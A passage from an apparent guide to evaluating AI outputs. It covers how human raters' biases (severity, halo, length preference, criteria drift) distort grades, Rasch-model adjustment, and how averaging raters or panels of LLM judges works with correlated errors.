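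The ranking of agents hardly changes between thresholds of 75% and 90%, so a team that only wants to choose between models can tolerate a poorly justified threshold. A team deciding whether any of them is good enough needs a well-justified one.

The gate, which requires every part to score at least 3, made little difference here. Without it, only five more of the 1,463 results would have passed. With four equally weighted parts and a threshold of 4.25, a result with a 2 on one part can pass only if every other part gets a 5, and a result with a 1 can't pass at all. The 85% cutoff therefore already rejects most of the results that the gate would reject, much as the cutoff of 95 did for the Galen translations.

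The ranking becomes less stable at the strictest cutoff, 95%, because so few results pass that small differences decide the order. Opus 5.5 drops from joint first to joint third, and two of the 19 combinations pass no tasks. Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5.5 by three tasks, with 12 passes against 9.

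## How human raters bias the grades

A strict rater lowers a system's pass rate much as a higher cutoff would, except that nobody decided to raise the standard.

Call an output's true grade the one that careful experts would settle on under the same rubric. A rater can miss it through *random error*, which varies from one grade to the next, as when the same summary gets a 3 on Monday and a 5 on Tuesday. A rater can also miss it through *bias*, which pushes grades in a consistent direction. If t is the true grade, b the bias and e the random error, the rater's grade is

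x = t + b + e

Averaging more grades shrinks the random error e but not the bias b. Suppose a system's outputs have a true mean of 3.8, the raters are 0.5 too generous, and random error has a standard deviation of 1. With 25 grades, the mean will be around 4.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 4.7, so a team with a threshold of 4.0 can't tell whether the system passes. With 400 grades, the interval runs from 4.2 to 4.4, and the system appears to pass clearly even though its true mean is below the threshold. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, make this point about rankings based on LLM judges, and it applies equally to human raters.

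### The main biases

Psychologists and exam boards have names for the commonest biases. The table gives an example of each on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Bias | What the rater does | True grades | Grades given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Grades lower than others do | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Leniency | Grades higher than others do | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Central tendency | Keeps to the middle of the scale | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 3, 4 |
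| Halo | Lets an overall impression spill into separate qualities | clarity 5, accuracy 2 | clarity 5, accuracy 4 |
| Order effect | Grades an output against the one before it | 3 after a 5, 3 after a 1 | 2, 4 |
| Drift | Changes standard as the work goes on | 3 in the morning, 3 in the afternoon | 3, 4 |

Central tendency is easy to miss because it can leave the mean unchanged. In the table, both the true grades and the given grades average 3. But with a threshold of 4, two of the four outputs should pass and only one does.

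Real raters often show several biases together. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), two people graded how trustworthy 180 claims seemed. One rater's grades averaged 3.53 and the other's 2.75, but they disagreed mostly about claims in the middle and upper part of the scale, so adding the 0.78 difference to the stricter rater's grades would not have made the two sets match.

The halo effect is a particular problem for gates, because a gate works only if raters judge the quality it checks separately from the others. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by including outputs that a model had written for a different request. These outputs were irrelevant, but there was no reason to expect them to contain more false statements or contradictions. The raters, who were paid online workers, reported more of both. The researchers suspect that people form a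 quick impression of an output and then find errors to match. The same habit could lead a doctor to miss a wrong dose in a well-written summary.

### How severity can decide a release

Suppose two systems both have a true mean grade of 3.8 and face a threshold of 4.0. Lenient raters grade the first system 0.5 points too high, and severe raters grade the second 0.5 points too low. The team releases the first system with a score of 4.3 and rejects the second with a score of 3.3, although it should have rejected both.

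Giving both systems to the same raters would make the comparison fair, but the team might still make the wrong decision about release. If the lenient group graded both, the systems would tie at 4.3 and the team would release two inadequate systems. A team that only wants to pick the better system can therefore use severe or lenient raters, as long as they grade both systems alike, but a team with a threshold also has to know how severe its raters are.

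### The many-facet Rasch model

Exam boards often estimate severity with the *many-facet Rasch model*, which the measurement specialist John Linacre published in 1989. It predicts how likely a rater is to give one grade instead of the grade just below it:

log( P(grade k) / P(grade k − 1) ) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

The left side is the log-odds of the higher grade. It is zero when the two grades are equally likely and positive when the higher one is more likely. On the right side:

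- θ is the quality of the output.
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion. If models often get dates wrong, "correct dates" has a higher δ than "right product".
- ρ is the severity of the rater.
- τₖ is the threshold of the step from grade k − 1 to grade k. Moving from a 4 to a 5 may take a larger improvement than moving from a 3 to a 4.

Suppose a summary has a quality of 1.5, the criterion's difficulty is 0.3, and the step from 3 to 4 has a threshold of 0.7. For a rater of average severity, ρ is 0 and the log-odds are 1.5 − 0.3 − 0 − 0.7 = 0.5. If the rater gives either a 3 or a 4, the chance that it's a 4 is about 62%. For a stricter rater with a severity of 1, the log-odds are −0.5 and the chance falls to 38%. Nobody knows these values in advance, so software searches for the values that best account for all the grades.

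The search needs raters to overlap. If rater A grades only the first system's outputs and rater B only the second's, and B's grades are lower, then either the second system is worse or B is stricter. The equation can't separate the two explanations, because adding any constant c to both the quality of B's outputs and B's severity changes nothing:

(θ + c) − (ρ + c) = θ − ρ

If raters A and B both grade 20 of the same outputs, and B's grades on those are a point lower, the gap must come from the raters. If B also shares other outputs with rater C, you can compare A with C through B. But having several raters per output doesn't guarantee that all the raters are linked this way. If two groups of five raters have no outputs in common, the groups are as hard to compare as two single raters with no outputs in common.

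Quality on the log-odds scale can't be compared directly with a threshold of 4 out of 5. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of essays by language learners, converts it back into a "fair average", the grade that a rater of average severity would be expected to give. But the average rater may be lenient too. If every rater in the pool is 0.5 points too generous, a system that deserves 3.8 still gets a fair average of 4.3 and passes. The model corrects for differences between raters, but detecting an error they all share requires an outside standard.

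The standard many-facet Rasch model makes two strong assumptions, that all raters are equally consistent and that each rater's severity stays fixed from the first output to the last. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) criticizes both. Its version adds a term for carry-over from the previous output and lets a rater's ability to tell good from bad change gradually, as it might with practice or fatigue. Such a model needs a record of the order in which each rater worked, which is easy to keep.

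Even a model that fits well leaves much of the variation unexplained. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, applied the standard version to grades that three experts and five crowd workers gave to 1,600 news summaries. After the adjustment for severity and criterion, individual grades still differed from the model's predictions by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale (root mean square error). Grades were least predictable for coherence, which raters can't check against a source text. *Rating the Raters* (2026) recommends treating a poor fit as information about the raters, the criteria or the quality being measured, rather than adjusting the model until it fits. If grades for "coherence" fit badly, the team should probably find out what its raters think the word means.

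### A ranking that changed after adjustment

In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied the model to grades that OpenAI had collected for a 2020 study of summarisation. Fifteen trained raters had graded summaries of 639 news articles on accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 systems, counting the human-written summaries and a baseline that copied each article's first three sentences.

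Agreement between raters was modest. For summaries graded by at least two people, weighted kappa was 0.50 for accuracy, 0.48 for coverage, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low values to the large number of 7s, since kappa falls when most grades are the same. On accuracy, the raters gave identical grades 68.5% of the time.

Most raters had a severity near zero, but three were consistently lenient and three mostly severe. Rater 10, one of the severe raters, also showed strong central tendency, which means avoiding both ends of the scale. This version of the model gives each rater their own step thresholds, and a rater with central tendency has thresholds that are far apart.

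The researchers then ranked the systems in three ways:

| Method | Best-scoring models |
|---|---|
| Plain average of the grades | T5, then a model trained on news summaries, then a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback |
| Statistical model without rater effects | T5, then the 6.7-billion-parameter human-feedback model |
| Many-facet Rasch model | Two human-feedback models, with 6.7 and 1.3 billion parameters, ahead of T5 |

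After the adjustment for raters, the two human-feedback models also beat the human-written summaries. The models not trained in summarisation stayed near the bottom throughout. The researchers conclude that plain averages could lead a developer to choose the wrong system, since some systems looked good only because their raters were lenient.

That explanation is open to doubt because most raters graded all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. A strict rater would have lowered every system's grades by a similar amount, leaving the ranking much the same. Severity could still have affected the ranking if a rater was harder on some systems than on others. Estimates of raters' severity did vary between systems, but some were based on few grades.

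Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fit the model to each system separately because they couldn't estimate a single model for all of them. Each fit has its own zero point, and quality can be compared across fits only if those zero points match, so the new ranking may come partly from the method.

The study presents its results as a proof of concept, not a definitive analysis, and calls for the work to be repeated with more grades and more qualities. It gives good evidence that trained raters differ in severity and in how they use the scale, but much weaker evidence that the human-feedback models were really the best.

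### Length, confidence and fluency

Raters may also respond to obvious features that have little to do with whether an output is correct. In the best-known early example, Hosking and colleagues (2023) told models to answer in a cautious or an authoritative tone, then asked online workers who couldn't see those instructions to mark outputs that contained a factual error. The researchers then checked about 60 outputs in each style themselves.

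| Tone | Outputs with errors, according to online workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers' order is the reverse of the researchers', with the fewest errors found in the authoritative outputs, which had the most. Tone doesn't explain the whole gap between the two groups, since the workers missed most errors in ordinary outputs too. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of outputs, which is too little to pay for much fact-checking. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their grades aren't a perfect standard either. But the gap was 22 percentage points for authoritative outputs and 5 for cautious ones, which is hard to explain unless tone had an effect.

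*Polyrating* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024), another early study, measured several such preferences together using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. It estimated that differences in length shifted ratings by 41 points on average, when only 50 points separated the best model from the tenth best. Readability raised ratings by 11 points, and a more formal style lowered them by 15. Being shown first or second changed them by less than 3. These figures describe which answers people chose, and a longer answer may have won because it contained more.

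In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers assessed work that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced for 30 legal tasks when prompted to write at three levels of quality. When the lawyers compared outputs from different levels, they preferred the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. But that output was also longer in 99.3% of these pairs, so the lawyers could have been responding to its quality or its length.

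The researchers therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again. In each pair, the researchers had kept the excellent output and replaced the weaker one with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The lawyers chose the excellent output 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, Yang and colleagues assume that length helped the excellent output before the change as much as it hurt it afterwards:

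before = 0.5 + Q + L  
after = 0.5 + Q − L

Here L is the part associated with length and Q is everything else. Solving the two equations gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0. The lawyers originally chose the excellent output more often than the 50% expected from guessing, and about two-thirds of that excess was associated with length. This estimate is imprecise, since the 95% interval for the share not associated with length is 6% to 57%.

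Yang and colleagues don't call all of this bias. A longer legal memo may cover exceptions a client needs to know about, and rewriting the weaker output may have improved it. Still, expertise evidently doesn't protect raters from the problem, since these lawyers had a median of ten years' experience and making the weaker work longer was enough to remove their preference for the better work.

The result also weakens the case for comparisons over rubrics. When the lawyers scored outputs with a rubric, the better output got the higher score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 66.9% for comparisons. But the equations imply that if length had favoured neither side, lawyers in the follow-up would have chosen the excellent output about 57% of the time, which is close to the rubric's figure. Length may have raised the rubric scores too, so comparing these two figures isn't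 quite fair either.

The size of the length effect varies between settings. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, puts people's bias towards longer responses at 12.9% and finds almost no preference for whichever response came first. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which covers several languages, the preference for length was strongest in Hindi, where people favoured the longer response on relevance 85.6% of the time. But in the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. A team therefore can't rely on a correction from another study and should measure the effect on its own outputs.

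Evidence on fluency is less exact. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who trusted well-structured answers, filled in gaps themselves and had trouble spotting contradictions. Their scores stayed mostly positive even when the content was biased or out of date. Flattery may have a similar effect. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), persuaders tried to talk people into right or wrong answers. In one analysis, flattery was the only tactic that predicted success, multiplying the odds by about 2.5. The participants were choosing answers rather than grading outputs, so the size of the effect may not carry over to raters.

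### Criteria that change during grading

Raters' standards can also change because of what they read. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Who Validates the Validators?* by watching nine experienced developers grade a model's outputs with a tool that turned the developers' criteria into automatic checks. In one task, the model had to list the people, companies and other named things mentioned in tweets.

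Some developers changed their criteria as they graded, which the researchers called *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing a kind of bad output they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any list that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model included other words, they decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. One of these two also said twice that they had failed an output only to stay consistent with earlier grades, not because they thought it was bad.

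One could object that these developers were learning rather than becoming biased. One of them said of the criteria, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Teachers also revise their marking schemes when they find mistakes they hadn't foreseen. Shankar and colleagues sympathize with this view and doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because people adapt them to the outputs they see. Later tools build on this idea. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), for example, describes one that derives scoring criteria from the outputs themselves.

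The objection is convincing when raters add a criterion because they have noticed a need, but less so when they relax one because the model keeps failing it. As with Angoff estimates, the standard should depend on what the user needs, not on what the model tends to get wrong. A useful test is whether the rater could justify the new criterion to someone who had never seen this model's outputs.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) shows both kinds of change. Nutrition experts, mathematics educators and ordinary users wrote criteria for a model's answers, first from the request alone and then after reading an output. One nutrition expert saw the model recommend diets that the expert considered harmful and added a rule against them, which was a clear improvement. But the nutrition experts also paid less attention to allergens after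 reading an output, even though allergens were as dangerous as before. On average, they wrote 1.6 criteria about allergens beforehand and 0.4 afterwards, while criteria about whether the answer was understandable rose from none to 4.2.

The researchers suggest that experts write their criteria before they see any outputs, then review some outputs to find criteria they missed. They didn't test whether this leads to more reliable grades, but writing the criteria first keeps the original list on record, so nobody can drop one without noticing.

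Changing the grading criteria halfway through makes the grades inconsistent, even if the new criteria are better. Suppose a rater grades 100 summaries from the shop's old system and then 100 from its new one. After the first 100, the rater realises that agents need to know about unanswered emails, and starts failing summaries that leave them out. The new system will look worse even if it mentions the emails just as often. The shop should keep the new criterion and have the rater regrade the first 100.

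### Which remedies work

The easiest remedy is often a clearer rubric. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes a rubric that asked for a "thorough and accurate explanation" with supporting details from a text. The revised rubric asked for the required concept and two supporting details. Changes of this kind raised agreement between raters by up to 30%. Higher agreement doesn't prove less bias, though, since raters who are all lenient can agree perfectly.

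**Anchor outputs**, whose grades experts have already settled, can reveal a bias that all the raters share. The team mixes them in with the other outputs without telling the raters which they are. If 20 anchors have a settled mean of 3.5 and a rater gives them a mean of 4.0, the rater seems to be too lenient by 0.5 points. If the differences from the settled grades have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error is 0.8/√20, or about 0.18, so the true leniency is probably between 0.1 and 0.9 points. Twenty anchors are enough to detect a serious bias but not to correct for it precisely. Spreading the anchors through the work also shows whether a rater's grading drifts over time.

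An anchor with a wrong grade misleads the raters who use it. The bankers in BankerToolBench admitted missing important checks, and other raters would learn to miss them too from anchors graded that way. The experts who settle the grades therefore need enough time to check each output against its source.

**Training** seems to help with severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that some research finds few large rater effects among the career raters whom big testing organisations train and monitor. AI developers often hire smaller pools of raters for short projects and train them less, so one unusual rater can affect the results more. The lawyers' response to length suggests that general experience does not replace training in the task.

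The order in which raters do their tasks may also affect the grades. In Hosking and colleagues' study, raters' overall grades followed specific errors more closely when they checked for those errors first. The researchers treat this as an unwanted influence, but it is useful to a team that cares about errors. Asking raters to verify the remedy, the product and the dates before they give an overall grade should make them less likely to miss a mistake in a fluent answer.

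Hiding the source prevents raters from favouring a model they like or marking down one they distrust, but it doesn't stop some raters from grading more strictly than others. The two raters in *Beyond Belief* saw only an identifier, the topic and the claim, and their mean scores still differed by 0.78. Hiding the source also fails if the output reveals which model wrote it, as Grok's sometimes did in GDPval.

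**Random assignment** of outputs to raters keeps one system from getting all the lenient raters. Suppose five raters in a pool of ten grade 0.5 points too high, the other five grade 0.5 points too low, and the team picks two at random to grade a whole system. There is a 22% chance that both are lenient, in which case a system with a true mean of 3.8 scores 4.3 and passes. If all ten raters instead grade equal, randomly chosen shares of the outputs, their biases cancel out on average. Shuffling the order of the outputs also cancels out drift on average. Neither randomising nor hiring more raters from the same pool corrects a bias that the whole pool shares.

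Statistical adjustment is most useful when many raters each grade a different part of a large evaluation set. A shop with two raters can skip the Rasch model and have both grade the same 30 summaries, compare their means, and discuss the summaries on which they differ most. They may find that one rater fails summaries for a missing order date while the other thinks the date is optional. Adjusting the grades would hide that disagreement, which the shop needs to resolve before either rater's pass rate means much.

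Raters' preference for length is the hardest bias to adjust for, because the shop must first decide whether extra length is a fault. If it removed all effect of length from its grades, it would also remove credit for useful details that take space. It could learn more by measuring how long its support agents take to read each summary and how often they then choose the right remedy. If long summaries take longer to read and don't lead to the right remedy more often, raters who prefer them are rewarding length that doesn't help the agents.

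## Averaging across raters

If one rater's grades are unreliable, a team can have several people grade each output and take the mean. The case for doing so rests on three premises:

1. Every grade is the output's true quality plus an error.
2. Raters' errors are independent, so if one rater grades an output too high, the others are no more likely to.
3. The errors centre on zero, so the high ones balance the low ones.

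If all three hold, the errors cancel out and the mean gets closer to the true quality with each added rater, but in practice none holds completely.

### What averaging does to errors

Suppose k raters grade the same complaint summary and each rater's error has variance σ². If the errors are independent, their sum has variance kσ². Dividing the sum by k to get the mean divides the variance by k², which leaves

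error variance of the mean = kσ² / k² = σ² / k

If a single rater is typically off by 1 point, the mean of five raters is typically off by 1/√5, or about 0.45 points. Halving that error takes 20 raters in total.

Now suppose any two raters' errors have a correlation of r, perhaps because the same misleading sentence fools them both. Each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of raters then adds rσ² to the variance of the sum:

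error variance of the mean = [kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²] / k² = σ² × [r + (1 − r)/k]

Adding raters shrinks the (1 − r)/k term but doesn't change r. If r is 0.3, the error variance of the average stays above 30% of a single rater's, even with a thousand raters.

Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the raters share. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) when a single rater's random error is 1 point.

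| Raters per output | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.3 | Correlated at 0.3, and everyone 0.5 too generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Averaging reduces the effect of individual differences in severity if the team draws raters at random. *Disparities in ratings of internal and external applicants*, a study of how schools rate job applicants, divides both the variation between raters and the leftover error by the number of raters.

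Raters' errors also can't average out to zero at the ends of a scale. A perfect summary deserves a 5 on a five-point scale, so a rater's mistake can only lower its grade. If 70% of raters give it a 5, 20% a 4 and 10% a 3, its mean will settle at 4.6 however many people grade it, and a team that requires a mean of 4.8 would reject it.

### Diminishing returns

The psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula in 1910 that predicts how reliability rises with the number of raters. Reliability here means the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that isn't error. If ρ₁ is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the mean of k raters is

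ρₖ = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁)

Averaging k raters with independent errors reduces the error variance from σ² to σ²/k. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.40, its error variance is 1.5 times the true variance. Averaging five raters reduces this to 0.3 times the true variance, so reliability rises to 1/1.3, or 0.77.

| Raters | Reliability of the mean | Gain per added rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | – |
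| 3 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.006 |

Single-rater reliabilities around 0.40 are common for subjective qualities. *PainterBench* (2026) calculates a single-rater reliability of 0.39 for people's creativity grades of 11,075 drawings, and the formula gives 0.84 for the mean of eight raters. In *Better Together*, people graded reports against US intelligence standards, and reliability averaged 0.50 with two raters, 0.61 with three and 0.90 with fifteen. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), a second rater raised reliability from 0.57 to 0.73, as the formula predicts.

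Some qualities are much harder to grade reliably. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), fifteen experts graded simulated counselling sessions on five scales. On four of the scales, a single expert's reliability was 0.20 to 0.26, but the mean of all fifteen reached 0.79 to 0.84. On the fifth, a single expert's reliability was 0.03, and the mean of all fifteen reached only 0.30. A team that gets a result that low should rewrite the criterion before hiring more raters.

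Solving the formula for k gives the number of raters needed for a target reliability:

k = [ρₖ / (1 − ρₖ)] × [(1 − ρ₁) / ρ₁]

If a single rater's reliability is 0.40, it takes five raters to reach a reliability of 0.75 and 14 to reach 0.90. *SCRIBE* (2026) estimates that reaching 0.90 for its own human ratings would take about 14 raters per item when people saw the items out of context, and 25 to 29 when they saw them in context.

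These predictions apply only if the added raters are like the existing ones. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the example of two trained students who judge how aggressive young children are. The researcher could train a third student, but if the raters were a child's parents, the researcher couldn't add a third. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), which applies the formula to five LLM judges, treats the result as an upper bound because the judges aren't interchangeable.

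A more serious problem is that the formula counts any error the raters share as real quality. Suppose 25% of the variation in single grades comes from true quality, 15% from a preference for long outputs that all the raters share, and 60% from individual error. Two raters' grades then correlate at 0.40, so the formula gives a reliability of 0.87 for the mean of ten raters. But only 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.06), or 54%, of the variation in that mean comes from true quality. Adding more raters would bring the reliability closer to 1, but the share from true quality would never exceed 63%. High reliability shows that another group of similar raters would give similar grades, but the two groups could both be rewarding length.

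### Nine judges, two effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), from Apple, is the best-known test of whether LLM judges on a panel are independent. The judges were nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and a judge counted as wrong if it disagreed with their most common answer.

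Kohli recorded each judge's answers as right or wrong and calculated how strongly each pair of judges' errors correlated. The average correlation, φ, then gives the panel's *effective sample size*:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

A panel's effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's. It comes from the formula for correlated errors above, with φ in place of r. The nine judges had an average φ of 0.391, so they were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the effective number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

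The study repeated the test on two similar sets and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers. The last column gives the estimated accuracy of a majority vote if the judges had made their usual mistakes independently.

| Test set | Effective votes | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
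| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choice of explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choice of answer (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Adding judges didn't help because they made the same mistakes. In the main test, all nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Together, the first five judges were worth an average of 1.96 independent votes, and the other four added only 0.22.

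Choosing judges from different developers didn't prevent correlated errors. Claude's errors correlated more closely with Gemini's (0.60) than the two OpenAI models' errors did with each other (0.44). Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because Kohli needed the correct answers to identify that judge. The nine judges' average accuracy in the main test was 67.5%, so a team that picked one at random would, on average, score 4.5 points lower than the panel. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses LLMs to label products for online shops, a panel of 21 judge set-ups was worth only 2.6 effective votes but still beat every individual judge.

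The effective-vote figure also overstates how much the judges' errors depend on each other, because some items are hard for everyone and even raters who work separately make more of their mistakes on those items. When Kohli shuffled the judges' errors among items of similar difficulty, which removes any other link between them, the average correlation was still 0.06. By the formula, nine judges with that correlation would be worth about six votes. Six is therefore a fairer standard than nine, though the actual figure of 2.18 is still far below it.

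Kohli also estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. But the study drew these labels at random from the 100 on each item, so the simulated raters' errors were correlated only through the item's difficulty. Ten real raters who each grade many outputs and share a preference for long ones would probably be worth fewer independent votes.

Newer judges are more accurate, but their errors are no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which makes their three votes equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Ten judges built from five small open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes on a larger sample from the same benchmark.

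A panel with more effective votes can still be less accurate, because the effective-vote formula measures whether judges' mistakes overlap, not how many they make. The three frontier judges' majority vote was right on 93.3% of the 400 pairs, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of six frontier and five small models that had 3.8 effective votes. On a set of safety judgments, where the frontier judges were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

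Choosing judges whose errors differ seems to help more than enlarging the panel. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges were worth only about two votes by Kohli's measure. The researchers then took the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them with models ranked 15th or lower. The right swaps made the panel more diverse and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. These gains are small, and finding the right swaps required items with known answers.

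Agreement among LLM judges is weak evidence that they are right. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had two human raters and five models label 90 items by whether a question in astronomy had since been resolved. Two frontier models from different companies reached a kappa of 0.60, while the two human raters reached 0.17. Every pair of models agreed more closely than any model did with a person. A team that looked only at the models' agreement would have missed this and thought the labels were fairly reliable.

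### More outputs or more raters?

A shop that can afford 300 grades could have one rater grade each of 300 summaries, or ten raters grade each of 30. For estimating the system's mean grade, one rater per summary is better if the errors are independent. With N outputs and K raters per output, the variance of the estimated mean is

(variance between outputs) / N + (error variance) / (N × K)

The budget fixes N × K at 300, so the second part is the same for every split, and more outputs reduce the first part. If the variance between outputs is 1 and the error variance is 1.5, the standard error is 0.09 with 300 outputs and one rater each, 0.12 with 100 outputs and three raters each, and 0.20 with 30 outputs and ten raters each.

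In a pass rate, however, random mistakes don't cancel out. Suppose 90% of summaries are adequate and each rater gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time. On average, a single rater will pass 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and grading more summaries won't correct that. The majority of three independent raters is wrong only 2.8% of the time and passes 88%. A team that needs a pass rate of 85% would wrongly reject the system if it used one rater per summary. It could have one rater grade most summaries and three grade a random subset, then use the subset to estimate how often single raters are wrong.

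Extra grades on the same output also don't count as extra outputs. Hossain and colleagues compared good and bad answers using ten judges and repeated samples of 100 pairs. The difference was statistically significant in 79% of the samples when they treated each sample's 1,000 votes as independent observations, but in 52% when they counted each pair once.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, uses simulation to study the split between items and responses per item. The simulation starts from real ratings of how offensive or toxic social media posts are, and generates similar human ratings and responses from two imaginary models. Model A's responses follow the same pattern as the human ratings, while model B's deviate slightly from it. The researchers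 then check whether a significance test detects that A is better, using different numbers of items and of responses per item. The responses per item include both the human ratings and each model's repeated answers.

The better split depends on what the team measures:

| Measure | Better use of the budget |
|---|---|
| Whether a model matches the majority label | Usually more items |
| On how many items model A comes closer than model B | More items |
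| How far a model's mean rating is from people's mean | More raters per item |
| Whether a model reproduces the range of opinions | More raters per item, often over ten |

Counting how many items each model wins ignores the margin of each win. If model A is off by 0.10 on an item and model B by 0.12, A wins, and it still wins if a few more ratings change its error to 0.11. That change does affect A's average error, so more ratings per item make the average more stable. For average error, Homan and colleagues found that 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters each, or 25,000 ratings. With a fixed budget, as many as 100 raters per item could be worthwhile.

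*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic", with more encouraging results. For every dataset, at least one measure distinguished the models with 1,000 ratings or fewer, almost always with more than ten raters per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), two of the researchers, who had simulated up to 500 raters per item, say that the usual one to five is often too few.

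That advice suits benchmarks of offensive language, where people's range of opinion is part of what the test should capture. It doesn't mean a shop needs ten agents to check whether a summary names the right remedy. The simulations also compare two models rather than testing one against a threshold.

Both studies treat each rating as if it came from a new person, although real raters usually grade many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by tracking who gave each rating. On toxicity ratings, where the same people had rated comments in batches of 20, the budget needed to compare accuracy rose from 500 ratings to 2,500. On a set of 350 chatbot conversations, the best number of raters per item for average error rose from 40 to 100, while the total budget stayed at 1,000 ratings.

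The rule that accuracy needs more items also has exceptions. One rater per comment still required the fewest ratings for the toxicity data, but the chatbot conversations needed 40 raters each and 5,000 ratings in total. The number of ratings needed also depends on how much the models differ. These figures assume that random changes affect 30% of model B's answers. At 20%, the number needed for accuracy on the toxicity data doubled to 5,000.

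For a small team, this is another reason to share the grading among many raters instead of giving it all to two.

*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests that a team can also save money by using more raters only where they are likely to disagree. Its models predicted disagreement moderately well from the text alone, but they did worst on items that split raters into opposing groups. It is safer to start with two human grades and add a third rater when the grades differ. This won't catch an error that both raters missed, so the team should also send a third rater a random sample of the outputs on which the first two agreed.

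### Other ways to combine grades

A mean across raters hides the spread of grades, just as a mean across outputs does. Grades of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 average 3.4, and so do grades of 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4. In the first set, three raters think the output is excellent and two think it is useless, while in the second, all five think it is middling. The table compares the two sets, counting a grade of 4 or higher as a pass.

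| Method | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 4, 3, 4 | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.4 | 3.4 | Comparing systems over many outputs |
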